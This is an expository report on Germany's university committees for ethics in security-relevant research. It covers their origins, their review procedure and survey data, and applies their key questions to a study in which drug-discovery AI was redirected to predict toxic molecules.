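# Germany's Committees for Ethics in Security-Relevant Research as a model for reviewing risky AI research

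## What the committees are and why Germany chose self-regulation

A Kommission für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung (KEF, "committee for ethics in security-relevant research") is a body at a German university or research institute that advises researchers on work that other people could misuse to cause serious harm. Under the usual template, a committee has at least five members from different disciplines, including a lawyer and someone from ethics, philosophy or theology. Researchers bring a project to the committee, which gives an opinion on whether the project is ethically acceptable and what might make it safer. At TU Freiberg, a technical university in Saxony, researchers can request a review with an informal enquiry and receive a written statement with recommendations at no charge. The opinion is not binding, and the researcher remains responsible for the work.

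No higher authority can overrule a KEF. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funder of academic research, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, set up the Joint Committee to support the KEFs nationally. It promotes the KEFs and supplies them with model rules, but it does not decide their cases. According to the current guide to the committees' work, the DFG and Leopoldina's *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung* (2026), more than 120 KEFs or comparable bodies were advising over 300 research institutions at the end of 2025.

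### What counts as security-relevant

The guide defines security-relevant research as scientific work that may produce knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misuse to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. This definition is broad enough to cover a linguist's work on improving speech recognition, because a government could use the results to monitor its citizens' conversations. *Wissenschaftsfreiheit und Wissenschaftsverantwortung* (2022), the DFG and Leopoldina recommendations on which the whole system is based, gives this example and also lists household robots and plant breeding.

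The committees deal mainly with a narrower class called research of concern, where misuse could follow directly and do considerable damage. *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, the Joint Committee's fifth progress report (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024), gives the example of AI methods that find flaws in the software of Wi-Fi routers, smartphones and laptops. These methods can help attackers as well as the people who repair the software, and many of these devices get no regular updates.

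Most cases therefore depend on the word "directly". Under the guide, misuse is direct when no further substantial steps lie between the research result and the harm. To judge this, a committee considers the skills, specialist knowledge, equipment, time and other resources that the misuse would take. Misusing a finished program for breaking into an unpatched router takes little more than a computer. A genetic analysis of a crop plant, made for breeders, might one day help someone attack seed stocks, but the attacker would still need a laboratory, trained people and probably years of work. The answer can change over time, since a step that requires a specialist today may not require one in five years.

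In 2022 the DFG and the Leopoldina defined research of concern by what third parties could do with it. In the newer guide they put "by third parties" in brackets, and in a footnote they ask committees to consider misuse by the project's own staff as well.

### The H5N1 dispute

The German debate grew out of a dispute over bird flu research. The H5N1 influenza virus rarely infects people, and almost only after close contact with infected poultry, but it often kills those it infects. In late 2011, as Opper recounts in the dissertation *Securing a Risky Future* (2026), two research groups submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on H5N1 strains they had engineered to spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier led the group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the group at the University of Wisconsin. Both groups wanted to know which mutations would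 make the virus more transmissible, so that health authorities could prepare for the same changes in nature.

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed the manuscripts and recommended leaving out important methods and data. In early 2012 the World Health Organization supported full publication, with misgivings. Some observers complained that this result was predictable because the organization's meeting had included too many influenza and public health researchers and too few biosecurity experts. The US board then reversed its position and agreed to publication in revised form. Meanwhile, influenza researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work from January 2012 to January 2013.

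All of this happened after the viruses had been made and the papers written, so the only question left was how much of the papers to publish. The German government asked the German Ethics Council, an expert body that advises it on ethical questions, whether the country's existing laws and codes of conduct were adequate for such research.

### The case for a law

The German Ethics Council answered no in *Biosecurity*, published on 7 May 2014. The Council wanted parliament to define "dual use research of concern" in the life sciences by statute, with an ordinance covering ten kinds of work, such as making a dangerous agent more transmissible or harder to detect. Researchers in public and private laboratories would be legally required to consult a central commission before starting such work. The commission would include life scientists, security experts and biosecurity experts from civil society,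 and the Council suggested attaching it to an existing institution such as the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency. The commission's vote would be advisory, but the Council also recommended that public and private funders refuse money to any project that received a negative vote.

Some members also wanted an approval procedure run by a federal authority, modeled on the one for genetic engineering. Some also held that the commission should vote against any experiment likely to produce a microbe that could cause a serious human epidemic if it left the laboratory, unless the experiment would probably bring a direct, concrete and preponderant benefit for human life and health. The Council as a whole left the question of approval open. Every four years, the government would report to parliament on how well consultation was working and whether an approval process was needed.

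The Council wanted a law mainly because Germany had no coherent body of law aimed at misuse. The country's many laboratory rules dealt mostly with accidents. Existing codes of conduct, from the DFG, the Max Planck Society and the Leibniz Association, covered only part of German research, and the Council concluded from experience in Germany and elsewhere that codes and awareness campaigns were not enough. It noted that most biosecurity experts agreed. The Council wanted the law in addition to such measures, and its first recommendations concern training and a national code.

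Its second reason was that the risk of misuse is harder to calculate than the risk of an accident. For accidents, a safety officer can multiply the harm an agent would do by the probability that it escapes. Misuse depends on what terrorists know, what they can obtain and the political situation, none of which can be reliably quantified. Drawing on the precautionary principle, the Council argued that society should have a transparent procedure in place beforehand when the harm could be very large and the odds are unknowable. It also saw value in a statute itself, which would settle who sits on the commission and what its remit is. If a federal agency took the decisions, researchers could challenge them in court.

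A single national commission could plausibly have handled the workload, which would probably have been modest. The Council estimated that Germany conducts fewer than ten projects of this kind a year. It extrapolated this rough figure from an American screening exercise that had found ten.

### The case for self-regulation

The DFG and the Leopoldina published their own recommendations a few weeks later, in June 2014, according to the DFG's *Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research* page. They adapted the recommendations from the Max Planck Society's 2010 rules and updated them in 2022. The two organizations ask every research institution to write ethics rules for security-relevant research and to form a KEF to advise on them.

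DFG and Leopoldina begin their argument with the constitution. Article 5(3) of the Basic Law protects the freedom of research, and parliament may restrict it only to protect other constitutional values, and only proportionately. Existing law bans research with certain aims, such as developing biological weapons, and regulates some methods and exports. The two organisations doubt that further legislation can do much, because the results of basic research are often unpredictable, and so are the ways other people will later use them. In their view, scientists who know a field can notice new dangers and react to them faster than a ministry, and are better placed to make the difficult value judgements that follow.

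The DFG and the Leopoldina also hold that individual researchers must do more than obey the law, because they have special knowledge and a special freedom. Researchers must look for ways others could misuse their work, and in a critical case they may have to change, postpone or abandon a project even if it is legal. They must also weigh the harm of not doing the research, such as a vaccine never being developed. A committee can advise them on this judgement but can't license research, because its powers must remain compatible with scientific freedom.

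The constitutional argument for self-regulation is probably weaker than it first looks. The Ethics Council worked from the same Basic Law and found room for a statute, since the constitution also protects life and physical integrity, and a duty to consult is a far milder intrusion than a ban. The argument about the limits of law is better. A statute built around listed pathogens would not have covered the router software, whereas the KEFs' remit extends to nearly every discipline, though without a legal duty to consult them.

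The underlying disagreement seems to be over the factual question of whether researchers will recognise a dangerous project and bring it forward when no law requires them to. The Ethics Council thought experience had already shown that they could not be relied on to do so. The DFG and the Leopoldina were counting on them to do it, and the Joint Committee's own surveys have since given some reason to doubt that they will.

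Germany set up the local committees but never created the national commission. The system has become less voluntary than its founding documents imply, because some funding now depends on it. In a March 2024 call for agroecology projects, the federal research ministry required applicants to involve their institution's KEF in advance, if it had one, and to document the result. DFG and Leopoldina observe that publishers and funders increasingly ask for KEF opinions.

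### Who does what

The Joint Committee first met in February 2015 and held its nineteenth meeting in September 2024. It usually has 12 members, all researchers, whom the presidiums of the DFG and the Leopoldina appoint for three years. Each organisation provides a chair. The Leopoldina's *Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research* page listed eleven people in December 2025, including a virologist, a chemist, a legal scholar, a peace researcher and one machine learning theorist, Ulrike von Luxburg of Tübingen.

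Much of its work is preparing documents that local committees would otherwise have to write themselves. It issued model statutes for KEFs in 2016 and rewrote them on 5 December 2025, and since 2020 it has offered a list of key questions for assessing a project. It also surveys the institutions' contact persons, publishes a progress report every two years and runs a forum where KEF members share their experience. It does not set ethical limits for the committees. DFG and Leopoldina call it inappropriate to prescribe universal ethical criteria or "red lines", and want each case judged on its own under local conditions. By contrast, some members of the Ethics Council had wanted a standing presumption against the most dangerous virus experiments.

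A KEF can ask the Joint Committee for advice on a question of fundamental importance if it includes its own assessment. For special cases that a KEF cannot adequately assess, the mandate, which Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert reproduce, allows the Leopoldina to appoint an ad hoc working group of specialists. The group weighs risks and benefits in close contact with the Joint Committee, but the institution where the work takes place remains responsible for the case. The two presidiums have extended the mandate to 31 March 2030.

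### The forms a committee takes

Institutions use different kinds of committee as their KEF. In September 2024, when the Joint Committee knew of 122 such bodies, 57 percent of the institutions with access to one relied on a specialised committee, set up mainly for security-relevant research. Another 38 percent used an ethics committee that had taken on the extra task. The guide describes these as classical medical ethics committees for research on human beings, and in its newer count they make up about a third of the total. The rest used a general research commission, as at the University of Rostock. Some committees that are not specialised bring in the expertise they lack. The ethics committee at the University of Mannheim, for example, calls in two additional members when a case is security-relevant.

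Many institutions share a committee, which is how some 120 bodies can serve more than 300 institutions. Of the 339 institutions in the 2024 count, 240 relied on a joint body and 99 had their own. The Max Planck Society has one committee for all its institutes. Fifteen Bavarian universities, mostly universities of applied sciences, run a joint ethics committee together with a competence centre, so none of them has to maintain its own permanent body. In Berlin, the Free University, Humboldt University and the Charité hospital share a KEF.

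Other institutions have no standing committee. Many rely on a single commissioner, who looks into a case on request and gathers expertise as needed. The DSMZ in Braunschweig, a national collection of microorganisms and cell cultures, works this way. Four percent convene a committee only when a case comes up. One of these is the Robert Koch Institute, where the Ethics Council had suggested placing the national commission.

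The network has nearly stopped growing. The DFG and the Leopoldina counted more than 120 institutions and organisations with committees or commissioners in 2022, and Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert see signs of saturation by 2024. Few universities of applied sciences outside the shared arrangements are covered, and some large universities also lack a committee. According to the register of early 2025, Ruhr University Bochum was still discussing whether to set one up, and Goethe University Frankfurt had no KEF, although its constitution committed it to civilian research.

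## How a project is reviewed, step by step

Committees often base their rules on the Joint Committee's model statutes. The version of 5 December 2025 covers a case from the application to the final vote. Institutions adapt the template to their own structures. At Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf (HHU, 2024), for example, the committee advises the university's leadership as well as its researchers. Many institutions presumably still work under rules based on the 2016 version.

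### Who sits on the committee

A committee needs at least five members, including a lawyer and an ethicist, and at least as many deputies. All must have research experience. The senate or an equivalent body appoints them for four years, and they elect their own chair. They take no instructions from the university and carry no personal liability for their committee work, which counts as part of their job and brings no extra pay. The university publishes their names, but the meetings are closed and the members must keep cases confidential. The committee reports on its work each year to the senate and the Joint Committee, anonymising the report if necessary.

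The template has no seat for a security expert, although the Ethics Council had wanted such experts on its national commission. Five people also cannot cover every field at a large university, so a committee will often need outside help to understand a project.

### How a case opens

Researchers should apply before starting a potentially security-relevant project, or as soon as such a risk becomes apparent in a project already under way. The application contains a short summary for laypeople and a precise account of the security-relevant aspects. Applicants must also state whether anyone has submitted the same or a similar proposal to another body, and with what result, which makes it harder to look for a lenient committee.

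The 2016 template had a higher threshold. As Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert quote it, researchers were to seek advice if a project carried "significant" security-relevant risks, particularly if it was likely to produce something that others could misuse directly. Under the new version, a potential risk is enough, so researchers no longer have to estimate its size before they ask for help.

A committee can also open a case itself when it receives a tip. It must protect the informant's legitimate interests as far as a fair procedure allows, and should disclose the informant's name only if it has to test their credibility. It does not have to follow up anonymous tips. Once a case is open, the people responsible for the project normally have no more than four weeks to submit the documents they would have included with an application. Members of the institution must answer the committee truthfully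 and give it access to relevant papers, but they can refuse on the same grounds as a witness in criminal proceedings.

This power partly makes up for the system's dependence on researchers coming forward, but it still requires a colleague who recognises the danger, knows that the committee exists and is willing to report the project.

### From the first check to the decision

The chair first checks whether the application is complete, asks for any missing documents and makes an initial estimate of the risks. This preliminary check should take no more than two weeks. If the project is not security-relevant, or its risks are negligible, the committee can approve it at this stage. Approval requires a unanimous vote of the whole committee in writing, of the members present at a meeting, or of a panel of the chair and two other members, if the committee has set one up.

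One doubtful member is therefore enough to send a project to formal review. The committee then discusses the case orally and should finish within four weeks, unless special circumstances require longer. It can commission expert reports, bring in specialists, demand further documents and hear other people involved in the project. The researchers have a right to comment on the facts relevant to the decision. They can also read the anonymised expert reports and submit their own.

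Four weeks is tight, because a meeting normally requires 14 days' notice. In the Joint Committee's survey for 2022 and 2023, which predates the new template, Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert found that committees took between one week and three months to deal with an enquiry.

The members try to reach a unanimous decision. If they fail, a majority of the votes cast is enough, and the chair's vote breaks a tie. Anyone who works on the project, or whose interests cast doubt on their impartiality, takes no part. Abstentions count as votes against, so a motion to approve fails in a committee of five if two members support it, one opposes it and two abstain. A negative decision requires the committee to conclude that the project would be unacceptable even with conditions, so the failed motion does not count as one. The template has no rule for cases where neither approval nor a negative decision gets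 a majority. Members who disagree with a decision can write a dissenting opinion, which the committee attaches to the decision.

The committee can issue a positive decision, a positive decision with conditions, or a negative decision, which is a recommendation not to carry out the project. It must give reasons for any conditions and for a negative decision. The researchers receive the decision, and the institution's leadership gets a copy.

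The committee's decision does not bind researchers, who can still go ahead with any legal project after a negative decision. Its conditions are not binding either. Any pressure to comply comes from others, such as the institution's leaders, who now know about the case, or a funder that wants to see a positive opinion.

The committee can reopen a case after its vote. If a serious or unexpected risk appears during the work, the committee must be told immediately. After giving the researchers a chance to respond, it can withdraw its approval in whole or in part, or add conditions. The template does not provide for routine inspections, so in practice the committee relies on the researchers to report such risks.

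### The questions researchers ask themselves

The statutes govern the procedure, and the Joint Committee's key questions help committees judge the project. The current list has 16 questions in three sets. At least 30 institutions use checklists or key questions, and several have based theirs on the Joint Committee's list. The University of Jena, for example, widened the questions to cover risks to the environment.

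The first set of questions helps researchers decide whether to consult a KEF. They consider whether their work is security-relevant, whether partners or funders could create additional risks, and whether any legal rules restrict the work. If such rules apply, the institution's compliance office is also responsible. A fourth question, which was not in the 2024 list, is about unwanted transfer of knowledge and improper influence by states or other actors in a research collaboration.

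The Joint Committee has also reversed the opening question. In the original list, DFG and Leopoldina's *Key questions for the ethical assessment of security-relevant research* (2020), researchers had to say whether their project was likely to be security-relevant. They now have to say whether they can rule this out based on current knowledge. A researcher who sees a small chance of misuse could honestly have answered no to the old question and stopped there, but now has a reason to consult the committee because they cannot rule misuse out.

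Taken literally, the new question covers too many projects. Security-relevant research is defined so broadly that few researchers in engineering or computer science could be sure their work falls outside it. Committee members already struggle to find the time for reviews and could not examine all these projects in depth. The two-week check makes the lower threshold more workable because the committee can clear harmless cases quickly. Not every institution has adopted the change. Researchers using Jena's published list still have to say whether security relevance is likely.

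### How the committee weighs a case

The committee begins the second set of questions by establishing whether it has the necessary expertise, whether it can describe the benefits and risks concretely enough to compare them, and what the researchers, their partners and their funders want to achieve. The remaining four questions cover the risk and what would have to be given up to avoid it.

The committee estimates how likely the results are to spread and lead directly to misuse. Older lists of factors for this estimate named only skills, knowledge and equipment, so the DFG and the Leopoldina have added time and other resources.

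Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert describe two case studies that show how much research can vary in how directly it can be misused. In one, researchers set out to make infectious horsepox virus, a relative of the smallpox virus, from synthetic DNA. The same technique might be used to recreate smallpox, but it requires so much expertise that few people could copy the experiment. The other is a study of which extremist material on the internet does most to radicalise young people. A terrorist recruiter could use its findings after reading the paper, with no laboratory and little training. The social science study could therefore be misused more directly, even though the worst outcome of the virus work would be far graver. A committee has to judge directness and damage separately, because research is of concern only if it could be misused directly and the damage would be considerable.

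The committee also considers whether the project creates or increases a risk, or leaves it unchanged because comparable results have already been published. Blocking a project achieves little if the dangerous knowledge is already public, but whether it is depends on exactly what has been published. Scientists had long accepted that a poxvirus could in theory be made this way. The horsepox project was new because it carried out the complex process, and a working procedure can help an attacker much more than the knowledge that one could exist.

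When the committee estimates the possible damage, it considers whether suitable countermeasures are available, such as ways to recall or trace a product or to limit the harm. For example, good smallpox vaccines exist, which lowers the expected damage from the horsepox work. Information, such as a genome sequence or the weights of an AI model (the learned numbers that make it work), can rarely be recalled the way a vial or a device can, because nobody can retrieve every copy once the file is public.

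Finally, the committee asks what harm might follow if the research did not take place. DFG and Leopoldina mention additional damage in current military conflicts, from climate change and from natural waves of infection. The horsepox researchers, for example, argued that their procedure could lead to new vaccines. Without this question, a committee could treat refusal as the safe choice simply because nobody would blame it for a vaccine that was never developed. Applicants usually know the most about the benefits but also have the strongest interest in stressing them, so an independent expert report is probably the committee's best check on their claims.

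### What the committee concludes

The third set of questions leads to the decision. The committee judges whether the work is research of concern, with a high probability of direct misuse, and whether the project is compatible with the values of the constitution and the institution's own rules. It also considers whether conditions or a different publication strategy would reduce the risk enough, whether to review the project again later, and how to make the researchers more aware of the ethical issues.

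The list has no scores or weights, and no answer automatically leads to a negative decision, so two committees could agree on every fact about a project and still reach different conclusions.

The Joint Committee accepts this as a consequence of having no "red lines". The DFG's and the Leopoldina's doubts about legislation apply here too, since a fixed list of forbidden work would soon have gaps. The risk also depends on who the partners are and how well a laboratory protects its materials. The DFG and the Leopoldina want the questions to strengthen researchers' sense of responsibility, and a list of prohibitions might encourage researchers to think everything else is permitted.

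Institutions can set limits beyond those in law. At the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Göttingen, for instance, reviewers also check whether a project fits the university's civil clause, its commitment to research for civilian or peaceful purposes.

The argument for judging each project individually is convincing for most projects, which differ too much for a common rule, but weaker for the few most dangerous experiments. If limits on those experiments were agreed in advance, researchers would know what is ruled out before spending years on the work, and a committee of five colleagues would find it easier to say no to a prominent professor.

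### Measures that reduce the risk

Most of the committee's practical influence lies in the changes it can suggest. The Joint Committee collected measures from the published statutes of KEFs and added to them. The 2026 guide has nine:

1. The researchers change the project's method or scope, or choose another research strategy.
2. They select staff and partners for reliability, and in some cases restrict a collaboration or give it up. Export control lists offer clues about countries where misuse is a concern.
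3. They adapt the way they publish and communicate the results.
4. They protect materials and data, for example against theft from the laboratory, and encrypt what they store and send.
5. They work with specialist bodies, such as the IT security department, the Central Commission for Biological Safety or state security authorities.
6. They document the risks, the benefits and the precautions before the work starts and whenever something changes. They show this record to the committee and mention the risks in funding applications.
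7. The project leaders, and where necessary other staff, learn about the specific risks and then train the rest of the team.
8. They report serious or unexpected risks to the committee's chair at once.
9. They abandon the project, especially when no other protection is available.

Publication offers the widest range of options. Researchers can delay a paper, shorten or omit the most sensitive results, release them only on request, or share them only with particular people or institutions. Each option makes it harder for other scientists to reproduce or refute the findings, so the committee has to weigh that loss against the gain in security. Researchers can say openly that they left something out for security reasons. The DFG and Leopoldina consider withholding results entirely justified only in special cases where other measures are not possible.

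Restricting publication also comes late, after the dangerous result already exists, and does not prevent theft from the laboratory or misuse by someone on the team. A change of method can prevent the result from arising, which is a good reason for researchers to consult the committee while they are still planning.

### An example: predicting toxic molecules

In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharma, a drug discovery company in North Carolina, published a study with outside colleagues on the possible misuse of their software. The company normally used the software to predict which drug candidates would be toxic, so it could discard them. For the study, the team used it to look for toxic molecules instead. Within hours, it had identified thousands of candidate molecules, most of them previously unknown, along with some known chemical warfare agents.

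Some members of the Joint Committee used this study to test the key questions in a simulated KEF consultation, which Jakob, Kraemer, Kraus and Lengauer describe in *Applying Ethics in the Handling of Dual Use Research* (2024). The reasoning below illustrates how a committee might apply the current questions to the case and is not the simulated committee's verdict.

The first difficulty is getting the case to a committee. Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist at the company, told Chemistry World that the team was initially at a loss when a conference on emerging threats invited them to consider how someone could misuse their work. They had been trying to make medicines safer. If they had had to state on a form a year earlier whether their research was likely to be security-relevant, they would probably have said no in good faith. They might also have said that they could rule it out, since the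 possibility had not occurred to them. The new wording helps researchers who have a vague suspicion, but those who have none need someone to prompt them, as the conference organisers did here. Shahar Avin, a risk researcher at the University of Cambridge, was more worried that the idea had been an afterthought than that the experiment had worked.

Once the team had planned the study, it clearly needed advice. A committee would have to bring in a chemist, a toxicologist and someone who understands machine learning, unless it already had them. It would probably also involve the compliance office, because DFG and Leopoldina included the Chemical Weapons Convention among the rules in the 2020 list. The study's purpose, to warn other scientists, would count in its favour.

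The assessment of directness depends on which result the committee considers. The team only predicted the molecules and did not make or test any of them. An attacker would still have to make a substance, keep it stable and establish that it acted in the body as predicted, and these are substantial steps. But the study also showed how easily someone could redirect software of this kind. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* identifies this as the hazard, rather than the particular molecules. A committee that looked only at the list of molecules would therefore underestimate the risk. Urbina and his colleagues also warned that other AI tools could help with the later steps, so an assessment of directness from 2022 may not hold for long.

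Opinions differ on how much the study adds to existing dangers. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee who writes on scientific ethics, said it is unclear whether even more toxic compounds would make a qualitative difference, since chemists have long designed new molecules and existing chemical weapons are already very toxic. This is a fair point about toxicity, but it leaves out countermeasures. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert report that experts worry about new substances because they are hard to identify and protective measures are lacking. The added risk may therefore come mainly from the molecules being new.

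Not doing the study would also have had a downside. Urbina had found no guidelines on the ethical use of machine learning in chemistry, and without the study, drug developers might have stayed unaware of the problem for longer. But a public warning can give people with harmful intentions a new idea.

Given these answers, a positive decision with conditions seems most reasonable. The committee could advise the team to publish the warning without the molecules or instructions for repeating the work, to store the results securely, and to come back if new risks appeared. The team did withhold operational detail when it published. These conditions would deal with the risk from this one study, but they would not affect the many other groups that develop similar software and have never thought of consulting a committee.

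## What the committees have decided and where review falls short

KEF cases are confidential, so outsiders know about them mainly from the Joint Committee's surveys of contact persons at research institutions. In four surveys covering 2016 to 2023, the contact persons reported at least 124 cases. The committees advised outright against nine of these projects, or about 7 percent. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert conclude that research of concern is still rare in academic science. These figures are not the latest, because the Joint Committee has since produced another report, which the DFG announced in *Wissenschaftliche Selbstregulierung und Sicherheitsverantwortung* (2026).

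### What the surveys counted

For 2022 and 2023, the contact persons reported at least 30 potentially security-relevant projects from only 11 KEFs. The committees cleared at least seven projects without conditions and eleven with conditions, and advised against two entirely. The contact persons reported no such verdict for the other ten, though committees discouraged at least two projects in part. The refusal rate was similar in the three earlier surveys, which together had seven refusals in 94 cases.

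Only 72 of the 142 contact persons answered the questionnaire, and their institutions have 59 of the 122 known committees. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert therefore assume that the real number of cases is significantly higher. If the other committees were equally busy, the total would be about 60 cases in two years, or 30 a year for more than 300 institutions. This estimate may be too high, since contact persons with nothing to report have less reason to answer.

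The survey also gives little idea of which fields the cases come from. Seven of the 30 projects were in biology, six in engineering and two in computer science, but the contact persons named no field for the other 15. Many also didn't say what the research was about, probably to protect confidentiality. There were therefore at least two computer science cases, but the figures don't show how often the committees deal with AI research.

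Of the 59 committees the survey reached, 48 had no reported case in two years, and the other 11 averaged fewer than three each. Most KEF members therefore get very little practice reviewing cases.

### Dangerous results and doubtful partners

The cases most similar to the H5N1 dispute involved pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The committees let the research go ahead but tried to change how it was done. In one case, the researchers were to return to the KEF for another assessment before publishing risky results. In another, the committee advised against creating any pathogen variant that other scientists had not already described. One committee recommended a higher biological safety level than the responsible state authority had specified. This case is a good argument for having a KEF, because the committee thought the precautions were too weak even though the researchers had met the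 legal requirement.

The recorded reasons for refusals concerned military ties. One KEF gave a completely negative opinion on an energy research project because it considered the project clearly an arms cooperation. Another advised against a project, in a field the contact person did not name, because the Chinese partners were known to work with the Chinese military. A third case involved simulation software that might be used in fluid mechanics and semiconductor technology. The committee discouraged part of the project because it included cooperation with a US and Chinese company that had close ties to the military. A committee also discouraged part of a materials science project, but no reason is on record.

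In the three cases where the reason for negative advice is known, it concerned the researchers' prospective partners or the purpose of the cooperation. Three cases are few, but the pattern makes sense. A committee can often reduce the danger from a result by asking for better containment or more cautious publication, but these measures do little when a partner in the project receives the results anyway. The usual test of directness also works differently here, because a military research institute may already have the skills and equipment that an outsider would have to acquire.

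Committees can have similar doubts about a project's funders. In an engineering project with an obvious dual use, the outside funder's conditions made the work look like contract research. The KEF recommended that the researchers take the matter to the institution's board and to the federal ministry that can issue directives to the institution. In a biology project, the committee had concerns about who had commissioned the work, and it attached special conditions on confidentiality and publication.

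The engineering case is unusual because someone above the committee could give a binding order. In the other cases, the final decision belonged to the researchers or their institution's leadership. The published descriptions end with the committee's advice, so it is unclear whether the energy researchers dropped their project or the pathogen researchers kept to their conditions.

### How voluntary the review is

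Researchers normally decide for themselves whether to consult a KEF, but funders can require it, as the federal research ministry did in its agroecology call. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, must assess for themselves whether misuse of their project could endanger people, animals or the environment. The programme's guidelines recommend that institutions set up advisory bodies for such questions, which is much weaker than requiring applicants to consult one.

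The DFG's code of good research practice is mandatory too. It requires researchers to use their freedom responsibly and institutions to have suitable structures for this. Neither duty obliges anyone to bring a particular project to a committee.

These rules leave gaps. Grant conditions do not apply to projects funded by a company or from a university's own budget. The agroecology rule also required less of applicants whose institution had never set up a KEF, so a university could spare its researchers a step by not creating one.

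Some institutions go further on their own. In its 2023 recommendations on working with China, the Max Planck Society says its institutes should no longer cooperate with Chinese partners in fields that a panel of experts considers too risky, particularly with institutions that are directly subordinate to the Chinese military or involved in military research. This comes close to the "red line" that the Joint Committee declines to draw for the KEFs, and it suggests that a research organisation can set one when the danger is specific enough.

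### Committees that few researchers know

A voluntary system depends on researchers knowing that it exists. The contact persons estimated the visibility of their KEF within their institution at less than 50 percent on average, and a quarter of them put it below 30 percent. These figures are only impressions, but the contact persons have no obvious reason to understate their committee's visibility, and earlier surveys produced similar answers.

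The institutions do fairly little to change this. Half of the contact persons said their institution had information about the subject on a website, and just under a third said it held public events or discussions. Twenty-four of the 72 reported training courses for staff. Only 14 knew of any teaching at their institution that covered the ethics of security-relevant research, so most students probably start a research career without having heard of the subject. The Joint Committee wants every degree programme to include basic ethics. That would help eventually, but the committee has no power over curricula.

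Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert also found that in many places the work is not yet an established, continuous process, and that institutions often have no way to keep the expertise they gain. A committee might see one case in several years, and its members serve limited terms alongside their other duties, so those who handled the last difficult project may have left before the next one. Shared committees such as the Bavarian one are probably the best remedy available, since they pool cases as well as costs.

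Slow reviews are another problem. The slowest take three months, which can make an applicant miss a funding deadline. Researchers are not required to request a review, so those who expect such a delay have a good reason not to.

### Why there are so few refusals

A refusal rate of 7 percent could mean that German research is mostly harmless, that the committees are good at making projects safer, or that the worst projects never reach them.

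The Joint Committee favours the first reading when it calls research of concern a rare exception. The Ethics Council's 2014 estimate of fewer than ten such projects a year in the life sciences gives this some independent support. But the surveys cannot confirm it, because they include only projects that somebody brought to a committee. The Council's estimate implies fewer than 20 projects in 2022 and 2023 combined. For those years, the contact persons reported seven biology cases and 15 cases without a field, some of which may also have been in biology. About half of the committees reported nothing. The contact persons also counted any project that was potentially security-relevant, which is a broader category than the Council's. The committees could therefore have seen nearly all of the dangerous projects or fewer than half of them.

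There is better evidence that the advice is useful. In 2022 and 2023, the committees attached conditions to more projects than they cleared unconditionally, and the conditions for the pathogen work were specific and demanding. If committees can usually make a project acceptable by changing it, they have little need to refuse it, and a low refusal rate is a sign of success. This evidence is limited, however, because nobody has published how often researchers comply with the conditions.

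The third explanation is the most worrying, and the evidence on visibility makes it hard to dismiss. Researchers who apply for review are likely to be the careful ones, or those whose funder requires it. Those who have not considered misuse, or who expect a negative answer, are less likely to apply. It is also difficult to believe that 48 committees, many at universities with large science or engineering faculties, had nothing worth discussing in two years.

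Most plausibly, the last two explanations are both true, and committees often improve the projects they see but miss an unknown number of others. To test this, outside experts could apply the key questions to a random sample of funded projects and check how many of those that needed advice had been to a KEF. Counting refusals cannot replace such a test, and a higher refusal rate would not be reassuring, since it might only mean that more researchers had found military partners.

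### Research security and civil clauses

The partner cases belong to research security, a growing area of policy that aims to protect research from espionage, foreign interference and unwanted transfer of knowledge. The DFG and the Leopoldina wanted the KEFs to deal with a different danger, the misuse of results. The two problems overlap when a foreign military wants the result, but either can occur without the other. A country may lose its technological lead when a battery design is stolen, even if the theft endangers nobody's life. A paper on a dangerous virus can be a serious risk even if every author is trustworthy.

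In practice, the committees get both kinds of question. Twelve contact persons said their KEF had discussed international collaborations in 2022 and 2023, mainly with partners in China but also in Russia, Iran, the United Kingdom and the United States. Sixteen committees had discussed export controls, more than the 11 that had advised on a specific project. Export control is a legal matter, and a university needs a trained compliance office to handle it. Finding out who is behind a foreign company takes language skills and sometimes intelligence information that a professor of chemistry or philosophy is unlikely to have.

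The committees' workload will probably increase. In 2023 the European Commission named ten sensitive technology fields and identified semiconductors, quantum technology, AI and biotechnology as the most urgent. In a 2024 white paper, it considered opening Horizon Europe's successor to projects that are not purely civilian. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert expect the EU to fund more research with dual-use potential as a result.

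More military funding also means more disputes about civil clauses. Bremen required its universities to adopt such clauses in 2015, but Bavaria banned them in 2024, so two KEFs could have to apply contrary rules to the same project for the German armed forces. Whether a university should do military research at all is a political question about its purpose, and a committee that has to settle it case by case will find it harder to be accepted as a neutral adviser on misuse. The public debate has also moved towards this question. *Militärforschung* (2026), a Wissenschaftskommunikation.de interview with the Joint Committee's co-chair, Britta Siegmund, about how such projects are weighed, is headlined with the question of whether to do military research, yes or no.

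The presidents of the two parent organisations, Gerald Haug of the Leopoldina and Katja Becker of the DFG, have warned against overburdening the KEFs with new tasks. In their preface to the 2024 report, they ask the committees to concentrate on the potential for misuse of specific results and methods, and call for adequate resources.

### Can the profession regulate itself?

Sabine Salloch, a medical ethicist, questioned the whole approach in *The dual use of research ethics committees* (2018). Society lets professions such as medicine and science govern themselves on the understanding that their members follow an ethical code and hold one another to it. Salloch argued that self-governance is not enough for biosecurity, because the issues reach beyond the scientific community. Most of the people a misused pathogen would harm are not scientists, and judging the threat takes more than scientific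 knowledge. She concluded that Germany needed legal oversight in addition to professional self-control.

Later evidence partly supports her concern about research ethics committees, which still do the work of a KEF at many institutions. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert note that the application forms of traditional ethics committees still deal mainly with the welfare of test subjects. A virologist working with cell cultures has no test subjects, and could fill in such a form without coming across a question about whether the research could be misused.

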